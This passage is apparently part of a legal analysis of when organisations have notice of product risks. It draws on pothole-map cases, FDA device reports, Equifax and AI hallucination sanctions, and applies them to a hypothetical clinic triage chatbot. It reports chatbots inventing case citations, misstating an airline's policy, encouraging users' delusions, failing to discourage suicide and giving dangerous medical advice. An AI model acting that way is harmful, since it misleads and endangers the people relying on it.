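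In *D'Onofrio v. City of New York* (2008), the same court ruled on two cases in which Big Apple had marked the right place with the wrong symbol. Pasquale D'Onofrio's feet caught as he walked over a loose grating near some broken cement, but the map had a straight line there, which means raised or uneven sidewalk. Ida Shaperonovitch did trip on raised sidewalk, but her map showed a line with a diamond at one end and, at the other, a mark variously described as a badly drawn X, the Hebrew letter shin, or a pitchfork without a handle. The map's legend contained no such symbol, and the judges could not see how a rational jury would find that it "conveyed any information at all". Both juries had found that the city had adequate notice, but the court ruled for the city in both cases.

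Location matters as much as the type of defect. In *Cohen v City of New York* (2026), a New York appeals court rejected the claim of a woman who had tripped in a pothole in a Brooklyn crosswalk, because the defect on the relevant map was in a different place. The New York Appellate Digest's *Question of Fact Whether City Had Notice of Pothole in Bicycle-Injury Case* (2013) summarises a case in which the city could not have a cyclist's claim dismissed before trial, because it was unclear exactly where the pothole was and whether the map showed it. An earlier ruling, *Weinreb v. City of New York*, was more generous still, accepting Big Apple's maps partly because the code did not specify how precise a notice had to be.

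Under these tests, an AI incident database would not give notice to the clinic with the triage chatbot. The entry about ChatGPT Health describes a different product, much like a map mark on the next street, and nobody has delivered it to the clinic. It may also be out of date, because developers replace their models and nobody updates the entry to show which faults are gone. However, no Pothole Law protects the clinic, so the patient can still argue constructive notice. The New York cases are more useful as a guide to what would give the clinic *actual* notice, which is a current description of a fault in the product it uses, sent to someone there responsible for dealing with it. A patients' group could send one by email, much as the trial lawyers did with maps.

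### Reports as proof of what a company knew

Medical device reports filed with the FDA are also used in lawsuits. A manufacturer must tell the agency when one of its devices may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, and the public can search these reports in the FDA's MAUDE database. A plaintiff suing over the same device may want to use reports about other patients to prove that the device causes this kind of injury, or only to prove that the manufacturer knew it might.

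The rule against hearsay often blocks the first use. Hearsay is a statement made outside court and offered to prove that its contents are true. But a report can serve as a warning even if it is false, which is why the jury in *Vassallo* could hear other people's complaints about breast implants.

The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied this distinction in *Worsham v. A.H. Robins Company* (1984). Margaret Worsham had worn a Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device made by Robins, for just over five years when a severe pelvic infection led to a hysterectomy. Her lawyers argued that bacteria had travelled up the device's string and escaped into the uterus through a break in the string's sheath. The trial judge let the jury hear ten documents containing reports of problems from doctors and company representatives, and replies from the Robins doctor in charge of the device. He told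 the jurors to treat the reports only as evidence of notice, and said he was not suggesting that the notice had been adequate.

Robins objected that the documents proved nothing in dispute, since it admitted receiving even more complaints than these. The appeal judges thought the dispute was over whether the complaints were enough to make a careful company act. Robins's witnesses testified that every company gets complaints about a new product and that these were few. However, there was evidence that Robins had known since 1971 that the string could draw up fluid, and since 1972 that the sheath could crack or deteriorate. The jury was entitled to decide that complaints confirming the company's own information created a duty to warn. The trial judge reduced Worsham's award to $1.45 million.

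The same few reports can be stronger notice to one organisation than to another. Ten complaints would have meant less to a company with no reason to worry about its string. Similarly, a published chatbot failure should matter more to a developer whose own tests have already found missed emergencies than to a clinic that has never tested anything.

*Golod v. Hoffman La Roche* (1997) shows that little evidence can be enough to get a case to trial. Ann Golod took Tegison, a psoriasis drug related to vitamin A, on and off for about five years and lost the sight in her right eye. The package insert listed several eye problems but described corneal damage as temporary. Golod's lawyers produced printouts from an FDA database with two reports of blindness in Tegison patients before 1990. They also produced reports about Accutane, an acne drug from the same company and chemical family, including one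 about a 17-year-old who had lost all the vision in one eye and half in the other.

The company called the reports anecdotal. Judge Sweet, of the federal court in Manhattan, agreed that they might be too unreliable to prove that Tegison causes blindness. He also called them "rather thin evidence" that anyone could have foreseen it, especially since the one long-term study of the drug had found no such risk. But a drug maker has a continuing duty to keep up with adverse reaction reports, and these reports might have shown the company that it needed to do more research, so Sweet let the case go to trial.

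The defendant had handled most of these reports itself, which makes them evidence of actual notice. *Bartlett v. Mutual Pharmaceutical* (2010), from the federal court in New Hampshire, is more important for anyone relying on a public database. Karen Bartlett had suffered a rare and devastating skin reaction after taking the painkiller sulindac, and wanted to use reports that the FDA and the World Health Organization had received. The court allowed them as evidence that the manufacturer "should have been on notice", so a jury could consider whether a drug company ought to have known about reports held by others. The ruling was about evidence, and the jury could still decide that the company had behaved reasonably. The Supreme Court later threw out Bartlett's verdict for an unrelated reason, a conflict between state and federal law.

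Defendants often reply that such reports are unreliable. In a 2016 case about liver damage from Tylenol, Judge Stengel of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania wrote that this argument "misses the point" when a patient offers the reports to show notice. *Federal Judge Stengel Finds for Plaintiff on Evidentiary Issues* quotes his explanation that companies record the reports precisely to have a "warning system". Such a system can be useful even if some of the reports turn out to be false alarms.

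The Supreme Court refused to set a minimum number of reports in *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011). Investors complained that Matrixx had kept quiet about reports that some users of its cold remedy, Zicam, had lost their sense of smell. Matrixx replied that the reports could not matter unless there were enough of them to be statistically significant, meaning too many to put down to chance. All nine justices rejected that as a general rule, because doctors and regulators regularly act on weaker evidence. They added that the mere existence of reports is not enough either, and that one has to consider their source, content and context. In Zicam's case, some of the warnings had come from medical researchers who suspected a biological cause.

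*Matrixx* is about what a company must tell its investors, so it does not bind a court in a negligence case. Its reasoning still suits AI incidents, because hardly anyone knows how often people use a given chatbot and a significance test would usually be impossible. Under this approach, the Mount Sinai study would carry more weight than a dozen anonymous complaints.

### How similar the earlier incidents have to be

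Lawyers argue case by case over whether earlier incidents meet the substantial similarity test. McConnell (2012), writing on a blog for lawyers who defend drug and device companies, describes a typical dispute in a suit against the manufacturer Ethicon. The patient's side offered a summary of forty-five earlier incidents, and the company answered with a chart listing how each one differed.

Judge Sargus, of the federal court in southern Ohio, had to apply the test to thousands of claims over hernia mesh made by C.R. Bard. The first to go to trial was that of Steven Johns, who said that the coating on his mesh had dissolved too quickly, exposing his organs to bare plastic and leaving bands of scar tissue called adhesions. Bard wanted to keep out any report about a patient who did not share Johns's medical background, including his age, obesity and diabetes. In *Johns v. CR Bard* (2020), Sargus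 called this too exacting. To show notice, an earlier incident can be less similar than it would have to be to show causation, as long as it would have tended to warn the company. He provisionally settled on four requirements:

- The patient had the same injury, adhesions.
- The surgeon had used the same mesh or another with the same coating.
- The operation repaired a hernia or a similar abdominal injury.
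- It was keyhole surgery, unless Johns could show that open surgery carried the same risk.

A year later, in *Milanesi v. C.R. Bard* (2021), Sargus rewrote the list for another Bard product. Antonio Milanesi's patch had no dissolving coating, but it had a plastic ring to make it spring open and a layer meant to keep it from sticking to the bowel. Reports qualified if they concerned a device with either part. In both cases, Sargus admitted reports about other products that shared the component the patient blamed.

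Atrium, another mesh manufacturer, wanted a narrower test. At a hearing in *Barron v. Atrium Medical Corporation* (2021), its lawyer Katherine Armstrong asked the court to limit the reports to those about the same product, the same injuries and similar surgery. Carrie Barron's side wanted to include other injuries as well, arguing that they all began with inflammation. Armstrong answered that every operation causes some inflammation, so this would let in too many reports. But she conceded that all of Atrium's meshes contained polypropylene, and that reports about the others might therefore be relevant to whether polypropylene belonged in a surgical mesh at all. The dispute affected about a hundred documents, a third of the exhibits on the parties' short lists.

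The same argument could easily arise over chatbots. "It gave bad medical advice" is as broad as "inflammation" and would cover the case of the man in Hyderabad who gave up salt. "It told a patient with worsening breathlessness to wait" is about specific enough. An underlying model shared with ChatGPT Health would be the equivalent of the polypropylene.

Some patients rely on reports that came too late to prove notice. Most of the reports that Johns's lawyers offered as a sample dated from after his operation, so they could not show what Bard knew when it sold the mesh. The judge in *Bartlett* called using later material to prove notice "a chronological impossibility". By Armstrong's account, the court in Atrium's case had already limited evidence of knowledge to reports that the company had received, or had the opportunity to review, before Barron's surgery. Including reports that Atrium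 had only the opportunity to review leaves room for constructive notice. Later reports may still matter where a company has a continuing duty to warn, a question that Sargus put off in *Milanesi*.

Lawsuits can also serve as warnings, but courts are warier of them. In the hip implant litigation *In re Smith & Nephew Birmingham Hip Resurfacing*, the federal court in Maryland noted that other lawsuits may be admissible to show notice or motive, but that they are often hearsay and likely to waste time and confuse the jury. In *Worsham*, by contrast, the jury heard that Robins knew of more than thirty suits over the same kind of abscess. Some entries in the AI databases are about lawsuits, and a judge might well treat those more cautiously than a doctor's report or a published test.

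In Johns's case, Bard also wanted to show the jury how low its complaint rate was, meaning the number of complaints divided by the number of meshes sold. Sargus admitted both numbers but excluded the rate unless a qualified witness presented it and faced questions about it, because a percentage worked out by lawyers looks more scientific than it is. But if Bard's managers had worked out a rate at the time and relied on it, that would have been good evidence of what they believed. A company that knows its denominator can therefore defend itself by keeping honest records of it. The clinic could do this by logging how many patients its chatbot advises and how many later go to an emergency department.

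### Hospitals and the reports about their equipment

All of these defendants made the product, whereas the clinic is more like a hospital that buys an infusion pump. The best precedent would be a ruling on whether a hospital should have known what MAUDE contained about its equipment. Such rulings are hard to find, perhaps because suing the manufacturer is often more promising and few patients have made the argument against a hospital. Their scarcity does not mean that courts have rejected the argument.

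In a Texas case about a recalled device, Bennie Grismore received a new battery for his spinal cord stimulator in 2015. The battery had been under recall since 2014, and he alleged that the hospital was negligent to still have it in stock, according to Becker's Spine Review's *Texas court rules lawsuit against hospital over recalled spinal cord stimulator battery*. A Texas appeals court revived his claim in May 2019. It decided that his expert was qualified to testify about how a careful hospital handles recalled devices, as HarrisMartin's *Texas Court Reinstates Claims Accusing Hospital of Failing to Remove Recalled Device* (2019) reports. No court had yet decided whether the hospital was negligent.

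In another case, a hospital left recalled heparin, a blood thinner, in its active stock, and a patient who received it needed amputations. Pharmacy Times' *Liability for Failure to Remove Recalled Product from Inventory* explains that the court compared the hospital to a grocer who leaves tainted food on the shelf after hearing of a recall. Removing recalled stock takes no medical judgment, so following medical custom would probably not be a defence. Leaving a chatbot on the clinic's website after the vendor has withdrawn it would look much more like the grocer's mistake than an error of medical judgment.

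A recall gives hospitals more specific notice than an incident report does. The manufacturer tells its customers which product is affected and what to do with it. A MAUDE entry records only that something went wrong once, somewhere, and the reader has to work out whether it matters. ECRI, an American patient-safety organisation, advises hospitals to have an effective system for handling product alerts and recalls, but warns that many patients may have been injured by the time a recall comes. A hospital that acts only on recalls will therefore sometimes act late, and no court seems to have settled whether that is careless.

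MAUDE reports were important in one malpractice case, but there the defense used them. In *Coolidge v. United States of America* (2018), the family of Howard Southard sued the federal government, blaming its surgeons after a stent graft, a tube placed inside an artery, blocked the arteries to his kidneys. The government's expert relied on MAUDE reports of grafts that had moved without any surgical error, and the court let him testify. A clinic could likewise use reports about similar chatbots to blame the product. That would be risky, because the patient would ask why the clinic had not read those reports before the chatbot went live.

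### Laws that keep reports out of court

Hospitals must also file device reports, but Congress gave them a protection that manufacturers do not have. Under 21 U.S.C. 360i(b)(3), nobody may use a report by a hospital, nursing home or similar facility in a civil case between private parties, unless whoever made it knew it contained false information. The protection also covers reports by the facility's staff and by doctors who report voluntarily. In *Johns*, Sargus gave the apparent reason, which is that hospitals will report more readily if they need not fear the consequences.

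The law protects the hospital's report, but much of the information in it can still be used as evidence. A hospital must tell the manufacturer about a serious injury, and the manufacturer must investigate and file its own report. In *Chism v. Ethicon Endo-Surgery* (2009), a federal judge in Arkansas held that the manufacturer's report is admissible even when it rests on what the hospital wrote. He quoted a congressional committee's statement that if a manufacturer simply forwards a hospital's report to the FDA, the forwarded report becomes a manufacturer's report for purposes of public access. The protection did not apply in *Coolidge* either, partly because the government is not a private party.

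The statute disadvantages injured people most when they need to find witnesses. Brazil, Marshall and Abracen (2001), in *The Admissibility of Medical Device Reports in Civil Litigation*, recount a suit over a Medtronic pacemaker in which the trial judge ordered the company to write to 4,000 patients named in reports and ask whether they would give up their confidentiality. A federal appeals court cancelled the order. In a second pacemaker case, a judge read the statute as barring the patient's lawyers even from seeing the hospitals' mandatory reports before trial. The statute also removes the most direct proof of a hospital's actual notice. If a hospital had filed three reports about a pump and then used it on a fourth patient, that patient could not show the reports to a jury and would have to prove the earlier failures another way, such as by questioning the nurses.

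Brazil and his coauthors, who advise manufacturers, caution them against reporting less to stay out of trouble. A company's best defence is often that it did not know of a risk, and the absence of reports helps to prove this. That defence fails if the company is found to have received complaints and not passed them on.

Congress went further with records of dangerous roads. To get federal money for road improvements, states must survey their roads and list hazardous places, and many feared that the lists would be used against them in court. Congress responded in 1987 with 23 U.S.C. 409, which it later strengthened. The statute prevents injured people from obtaining or using reports and data that an authority compiled or collected for this purpose.

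The Supreme Court upheld the law in *Pierce County v. Guillen* (2003). Clementina Guillen-Alejandre had died in a collision at an intersection in Washington State in July 1996. The county had already asked for federal money to improve the intersection, which suggests that it knew about the danger, and the grant was approved about three weeks after the crash. Her husband wanted the county's records of earlier accidents there. The justices held unanimously that Congress could protect such information because it could reasonably expect the protection to lead to more diligent surveys, franker discussion and safer roads. But accident reports that the sheriff had collected for ordinary police work remained available from the sheriff, even if the road department had copied them for its grant application.

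The result was hard on the Guillen family because the evidence most likely to prove that the county knew about the intersection was also evidence that Congress had chosen to protect. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on whether authorities report more because of the protection, which neither statute settles. People who propose similar privileges for AI incident reports face the same trade-off.

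### Software flaws with a published fix

Computer security has come closest to creating public records that companies can follow as instructions. A serious flaw in widely used software normally gets a number in a public catalogue, along with the versions affected and a link to the fix. Companies that use the software can look up whether their version has the flaw, which they can't do with a report that a chatbot once gave bad advice.

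Equifax, a large American credit bureau, is the best-known example of a company that failed to act on such an entry. On 7 March 2017 the developers of Apache Struts, a tool for building websites, announced a critical flaw and published a fix. The Department of Homeland Security alerted Equifax the next day, and the company's security staff told colleagues to install the fix within 48 hours. Nobody installed it on the website where consumers disputed errors in their credit files. Hackers got in through that site in May and stayed until the end of July, taking the personal data of about 147 million people.

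In January 2019 a federal judge in Atlanta allowed the consumers' main negligence claims to proceed, reasoning that Equifax had known of a foreseeable risk and allegedly failed to take reasonable measures against it. Equifax settled with the consumers and regulators that July for at least $575 million, so no jury decided the question. Equifax had actual notice, because it had read the warning and set a deadline. It would have had a stronger argument about constructive notice if it had never subscribed to the alerts, though a court following *The T.J. Hooper* might have held the failure to subscribe against it.

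In December 2021 researchers disclosed a flaw in Log4j, a logging tool used inside a huge number of programs. Within weeks the Federal Trade Commission, the main American consumer protection agency, cited Equifax and warned that it would use its full legal authority against companies that failed to take reasonable steps to protect consumers' data from Log4j or similar known flaws. A company could then hardly claim that it had no duty to find out whether it was using Log4j, even if the tool was hidden in a product it had bought. A deployer that doesn't know which language model its vendor uses is in a similar position, except that no regulator has issued a comparable warning about triage chatbots.

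Since November 2021 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency has also kept a list of known exploited vulnerabilities. A flaw is listed only if it has a catalogue number, there is reliable evidence that attackers are already using it, and users have a clear remedy, such as installing an update. The directive that created the list gave civilian federal agencies a deadline for fixing each flaw, by default two weeks for recent ones. The directive does not bind private companies, but a company breached through a flaw months after it was listed would struggle to call the attack unforeseeable.

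Most AI incident reports would fail the condition that there must be a remedy. The clinic cannot download a correction that makes its chatbot treat breathlessness as a serious symptom, so it has to work out for itself which precaution a reasonable clinic would take.

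## Rulings on AI users after repeated incidents

A lawyer who uses a chatbot for research can catch every invented case by looking up each case before citing it, but many lawyers still don't. A public database lists about 2,200 decisions that judges around the world have written since 2023 on court papers containing "hallucinations", or material that an AI system has made up. These lawyers are the best-documented group of AI users to keep making the same mistake, so the rulings are good evidence of what courts do when someone repeats a well-known error.

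### From Mata to Fletcher

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca after a metal serving cart hit his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that he had sued too late. One of Mata's lawyers, Steven Schwartz, had always practised in state courts, and his firm's research service gave him little access to federal cases, so he turned to ChatGPT. He had heard about it from the press and his family, and thought it was a kind of super search engine. He asked it for helpful cases, and it made them up. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed and filed the resulting document on 1 March 2023 without reading any of the cases.

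Schwartz testified in *Mata v. Avianca* that he "just never thought it could be made up." That was fairly believable in early 2023 from someone who had never used ChatGPT. Judge Castel did not have to decide whether a careful lawyer would have known better, because Schwartz soon had much more specific warnings. Avianca's lawyers wrote on 15 March that they could not find most of the cases, and in April the court ordered copies. Schwartz had searched for one of the cases, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, and found nothing. He and LoDuca still did not admit what had happened until 25 May. Castel found that both had acted in bad faith, through "conscious avoidance" and false statements. He wrote that the matter would have looked quite different if they had admitted the truth soon after Avianca's brief or the April orders. The lawyers and their firm had to pay $5,000.

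The reasoning in Mata v. Avianca resembles constructive notice under California's Civil Code, although all the warning signs came from the lawsuit itself. There was hardly any public record of similar incidents to rely on, and the judge called the episode unprecedented.

By February 2026, there was a long public record of AI hallucinations in court filings. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, the Fifth Circuit found 16 invented quotations and five other serious misstatements in a brief by Heather Hersh, whose law firm was appealing sanctions over a badly investigated lawsuit. Chief Judge Elrod (2026) cited news stories, training courses, scholarly articles, pleas from other judges, and a database kept by the lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin, which then listed 239 American cases involving lawyers. If ignorance of the risk had ever been an excuse, she wrote, "it is certainly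 no longer so".

The court's remark about ignorance comes close to treating a public incident database as notice to a whole profession. But Hersh had not pleaded ignorance. She first said that she had relied on publicly available versions of the cases. When the court asked her directly about AI, she said she had used it only to organise her arguments and break up long paragraphs. The judges did not believe her, fined her $2,500 and said the penalty would probably have been lower if she had been more forthcoming. Since the decision did not depend on what Hersh knew about chatbots, a later court could treat the remark as non-binding.

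The database was also only one of several sources Elrod listed, and nobody asked whether Hersh had seen it. The court apparently thought this did not matter, because a practising lawyer could have learned of the problem in many other ways. To make the same argument about medical chatbots, a patient suing the clinic with the triage chatbot would need to show that clinics had comparable warnings from their own journals, training courses and regulators.

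In *Ledoux v. Outliers*, a product liability case, dozens of false citations turned up in a Tacoma lawyer's filings. According to Law360's *LeDoux v. Outliers Inc et al* (2026), she "vehemently" denied the allegations in February 2026. By July she was apologising and blaming her unfamiliarity with two popular AI tools. *Federal Court*, a post on the Washington State Bar Association's blog NWSidebar, quotes the judge's finding that her "blind trust in these programs was unfounded". The judge relied on a bar opinion that lawyers who use technology must do so competently, which includes understanding its risks. The lawyer had to pay $3,000 and certify in every later filing in the case that she had checked the citations herself.

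On that reasoning, it would not have mattered much whether the database had 20 entries or 2,000, since the lawyer was at fault for using a tool she did not understand. The other side had also warned her about the specific errors before the judge stepped in, and her "corrected" filing repeated some of them. NWSidebar's *Federal Court Excludes Expert for AI 'Hallucinated' Citations* (2026) reports that in August the court also excluded an expert witness in the same case, whose report cited academic articles that AI had invented.

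### Did the record raise the standard?

One could read these cases as showing that the standard of care rose as the record of incidents grew. On this reading, a lawyer might reasonably have trusted ChatGPT in 2023, but not by 2026. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) comes close to this view, suggesting that early offenders could plausibly say they did not know that AI makes things up, and that judges became more willing to impose large penalties as this problem became better known.

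The largest penalties have grown. In April 2025 a federal magistrate judge in New York put the usual range for penalties at $1,500 to $5,000. Later that year an Illinois law firm and one of its partners had to pay their opponents a combined $59,500. In December a federal judge in Oregon ruled on plaintiffs' briefs containing 15 fake cases and eight fake quotations in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a family dispute over a winery. The judge used an Oregon formula of $500 for each fake case and $1,000 for each fake quotation, which came to $15,500. NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* adds that the judge dismissed the plaintiffs' claims for good and awarded the defendants legal fees. Washington State Bar News' *What Washington Attorneys Need to Know Now* (2026) reports a $110,000 penalty against two lawyers in the case.

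The typical penalty has hardly changed, though. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, calculated from Charlotin's database in October 2026 that the median payment in cases involving American lawyers was $3,000, including awards of the other side's fees. Hersh and the lawyer in *Ledoux* both paid sums within the old range. The very large amounts mostly reflect how much work the opponents had to do and how the lawyers behaved once the fakes were noticed. In *Couvrette* the judge remarked on a "total lack of remorse" and suspected that one of the clients had helped to produce the fakes. Another Oregon firm, which had cited two fake cases, admitted it promptly and took steps that satisfied the court, which imposed no sanction.

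A second reading of these rulings is that lawyers always had to check their citations, and the public record of AI incidents only removed an excuse for not checking. The clearest statement of this is Edwards (2026), in *Kattom v. Bondi*. After a client called him late one afternoon in November 2025, Kenneth Mayeaux believed that the government was about to deport the client. He drafted an emergency motion with ChatGPT and filed it the next morning, with several incorrect quotations and some cases that did not exist. The judge, who sits on a federal trial court in Louisiana, cited *Fletcher* but wrote that a lawyer's duty "remains unchanged" whether or not he uses AI. Mayeaux paid $1,000, the amount he had proposed.

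*Kattom* does not fully test the point, because Mayeaux admitted he had known ChatGPT might invent cases. A better test is the District of Kansas' *Lexos Media IP v. Overstock.com* (2026), a patent case in which five lawyers signed briefs with fake citations. Only one, Sandeep Seth, had used ChatGPT. He had practised for over thirty years, was caring for his dying mother and aunt, and said he had never used it before. The other four did not know a chatbot was involved, and two had not read the briefs. The court held that all five had broken the rules, though it spared the most junior any further sanction.

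None of the four thought they were relying on a chatbot, so it made no difference whether they knew that chatbots invent cases. They would have been in breach even if Seth had made up the quotations himself. Their duty came from Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, under which a lawyer who signs a document certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the law. The same rule applied in *Mata*, where Castel had begun by noting that existing rules already made lawyers responsible for the accuracy of what they file.

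The second reading therefore fits the rulings better. Even Elrod wrote that "the same sanctions rules apply" to AI, and said her court had considered a special rule in 2024 and decided not to adopt it. The proposed rule would have required lawyers to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a human had checked its text. Thirteen judges, professors and practitioners commented, and many thought existing rules were enough.

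Some rule-makers have since taken a different view. The UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the Florida Supreme Court amended its rules to require filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) describes similar proposals in California and Texas. These rules mostly restate duties lawyers already had, but a lawyer who has to certify each filing can't easily claim to have overlooked them. A growing record of incidents may therefore influence rule-makers more than judges applying existing rules.

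### How sanctions differ from negligence

A fake citation that an opponent catches in time is a near miss. It wastes people's time but may not change the result of the case, so it would not normally support a negligence claim. Rule 11 sanctions do not require an injury. According to *Gardner v. Combs* (2025), their purpose is to deter the lawyer and others from repeating the conduct, so the judge bases the penalty on what is enough to deter them rather than on anyone's loss.

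If Mata had sued his own lawyers for negligence, he would have had to prove that their carelessness caused him a loss. He probably could not have done so if Avianca was right that his claim against the airline was already too late. The incidents behind most rulings on AI users would therefore lead to few successful negligence claims, which is one reason to be careful about using those rulings to set the standard of care.

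State of mind can also matter more in sanctions cases than the objective test in *Lexos* suggests. The Kansas court acknowledged that the Second Circuit, which covers New York, requires bad faith when a judge raises sanctions without a request from the other side. This may explain why *Mata* discusses at length what Schwartz knew and when. A public record of incidents is more useful under such a rule, because someone who knows that chatbots invent cases and files the output unread is much closer to bad faith than someone who has never heard of the problem.

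The most important difference for the clinic is the source of the duty. Rule 11 requires lawyers to make a reasonable inquiry before they sign, and courts take this to include reading the cases they cite, without anyone having to show that a fake is likely enough to justify the effort. No comparable rule tells the clinic to check its chatbot's advice. Whether it must do so depends on Hand's formula, and therefore on the risk a reasonable clinic would have foreseen. Losing the excuse of ignorance did not change the lawyers' duty, but it could turn an optional precaution into a required one for the clinic, so the two readings lead to much the same result in a negligence case.

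However, the lawyers' precaution was unusually easy. Schwartz testified that he knew of free websites where he could look up a citation. The answer also doesn't change, and lawyers normally have time to check between drafting a document and filing it. The clinic's chatbot answers patients directly, at any hour, and nobody can look up the correct advice for a particular patient's breathlessness. The closest equivalent to checking every citation would be having a nurse read every answer before the patient sees it, which would remove most of the reason for having a chatbot. A judge who would not accept ignorance as an excuse from the clinic might therefore still accept a less burdensome precaution than the one lawyers have to take, such as testing the chatbot before launch and referring patients who report any of a few dangerous symptoms straight to a person.

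The lawyers' cases also show that a warning can go out of date. Anyone who learned from *Mata* would have checked that each case existed. Elrod observed that by 2026 the problem often involved false quotations or false statements of law attributed to real cases. Demir reports that one public tracker listed 933 matters in which somebody had cited a real authority for something it does not support. A lawyer who checks only that the case exists will miss these errors. Similarly, a clinic that reads about one missed emergency and fixes only that symptom may be guarding against an outdated form of the fault.

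### What the growing database shows about deterrence

Charlotin's database suggests that lawyers kept making mistakes like those in *Mata*, although the programmer Willison (2025) recalled hoping that the story would "inoculate a lot of lawyers" against them.

| Date | Cases listed | New cases per day since the previous count | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 May 2025 | 116 | – | Willison |
| 29 December 2025 | 712 | 2.7 | Bloomberg Government |
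| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | 5.3 | Charlotin |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 | Vaquill |

The October count comes from a vendor's blog, but it is plausible. Demir, writing the same month, found 2,203 matters on a public tracker, 1,264 of them from 2026.

An entry in Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, is better evidence than a newspaper story. The database covers decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on hallucinated material. It also includes some in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed, which Charlotin describes as a judgment call. Its 2,184 entries are not all sanctions against lawyers. By Vaquill's count, 1,492 were American, and 885 of those involved people representing themselves. Only 116 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers recorded a professional sanction, and some of those were just warnings.

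People without lawyers are a poor test of whether the record deters anyone, because few of them follow legal news. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) cites rulings that describe them as often unaware that AI can fabricate cases. Lawyers are a better test, and their entries in the record rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 by early October 2026.

The number of recorded cases can rise even if publicity and penalties have made users more careful. It depends on how many people use AI to write court papers, how often the AI makes things up, how many users fail to check, how often somebody notices, and how often a judge then writes about it. If AI use tripled, the share of users who don't check fell by half, the chance that somebody notices doubled, and the other factors stayed the same, the number of recorded cases would still triple.

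Detection of fake citations has probably improved a lot. Charlotin has built an automated citation checker from his own data, opposing lawyers have learned that a court may award them fees for the time they spend exposing fakes, and judges now know what to look for. The tools themselves may not have become much safer. Demir cites a study that found no consistent decline in invented citations across eight generations of ChatGPT models. Demir also asked six chatbot-style models to pick what an earlier case had decided from a list of options. When the list left out the right answer, they chose a wrong one 38% to 86% of the time instead of "none of these". Most of these models were small and cheap, and picking the wrong item from a list is a milder failure than inventing a case.

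The growth in cases shows that publicity did not stop the mistake. Hundreds of American lawyers made it after *Mata* became famous, and some courts had already concluded that lighter sanctions weren't working. But the growth doesn't show whether the share of careless lawyers rose or fell, because nobody knows how many filings involved AI. The UNC Law Library notes that we see only the cases in which somebody got caught and the court reported it.

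The pace of new entries is also hard to interpret. It roughly doubled in late 2025 and has since stayed near five a day. The leveling off could mean that lawyers became more careful or that courts stopped writing about every case. It could also reflect the limits of Charlotin's time, since he told Bloomberg Government in December 2025 that keeping up was "starting to feel a bit too much". The commercial research services Lexis and Westlaw label such decisions independently. In early June 2026, Lexis had 889 and Westlaw had 797, compared with 1,058 American cases in Charlotin's database, so the total is large by other counts too.

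A much better test of deterrence would be to check every citation in a random sample of briefs from each year. That would give the rate of fake citations, including those that nobody noticed at the time.

### Air Canada, Character.AI and OpenAI

Lawyers are professionals with a special duty to the courts, unlike most organisations that deploy AI. Air Canada is a more ordinary example. In November 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that customers could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket being issued. According to another page of the website, which the chatbot linked to, they could not claim it after travelling, and Air Canada refused to pay.

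In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation by its chatbot. Air Canada had argued, in the tribunal's summary, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this a remarkable submission and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate. It awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

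Moffatt did not need earlier incidents to win. Air Canada had written the correct policy and published it on its website, so it could have checked the chatbot's answers against that policy. The clinic's patient could use the same argument if the chatbot contradicted the clinic's own written advice on breathlessness. If the clinic had no such advice, the patient would have to show in some other way that the clinic should have foreseen the error, and published incidents would matter more. The decision does not bind other courts, and a tribunal deciding a claim for a few hundred dollars had little reason to discuss what other companies' chatbots had done.

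The suits against developers focus much more on what the company knew. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which makes the companion chatbot app Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in February 2024. She also sued Google, where the company's founders had worked on similar technology, and alleged that people inside Google had considered that technology too dangerous to release.

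In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando allowed most of the claims in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* to proceed, including those for negligence and defective design. She thought the allegations about Google's internal warnings, if true, could support the conclusion that Google knew of the danger. A judge has to assume at that stage that the complaint is accurate, so she made no finding about what Google actually knew. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, and no jury heard the evidence.

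The warnings that counted against Google in that ruling were private, so *Garcia* concerns alleged actual notice. It gives little guidance on whether a company should have learned from incidents involving someone else's chatbot.

Public officials have given developers more direct warnings. In December 2025, dozens of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI and other AI companies about chatbots that encouraged users' delusions, and described deaths that had followed. Like a pothole map filed with New York City, the letter went directly to the organisation that could fix the problem. Anyone suing OpenAI over a later injury of that kind would find it much easier to prove notice with the letter than with an entry in a database that the company may never have opened.

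Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed in October. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. The harms they describe include dangerous medical advice and a failure to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI disputes the allegations and points to the protections it has built for young users. The central claim is about what OpenAI told the public, so the states do not have to prove negligence for each injured person. Earlier incidents could still help them show that the company had reason to doubt its assurances.

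The clinic received no letter from an attorney general. But if its chatbot runs on an OpenAI model, the suits give it good reason to ask its vendor what has changed since the states complained of dangerous medical advice.

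## Economic and legal theory of notice, care and reporting

Hand's formula can show what a public record of incidents should change, if we have numbers to put into it. Suppose patients will use a clinic's triage chatbot 20,000 times a year, and a serious error, such as telling a patient in respiratory failure to wait, costs $1 million. For $100,000 a year, the clinic could have a nurse review the conversations and call back anyone who seems to be in danger, which would prevent half of the serious errors.

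### The triage calculation

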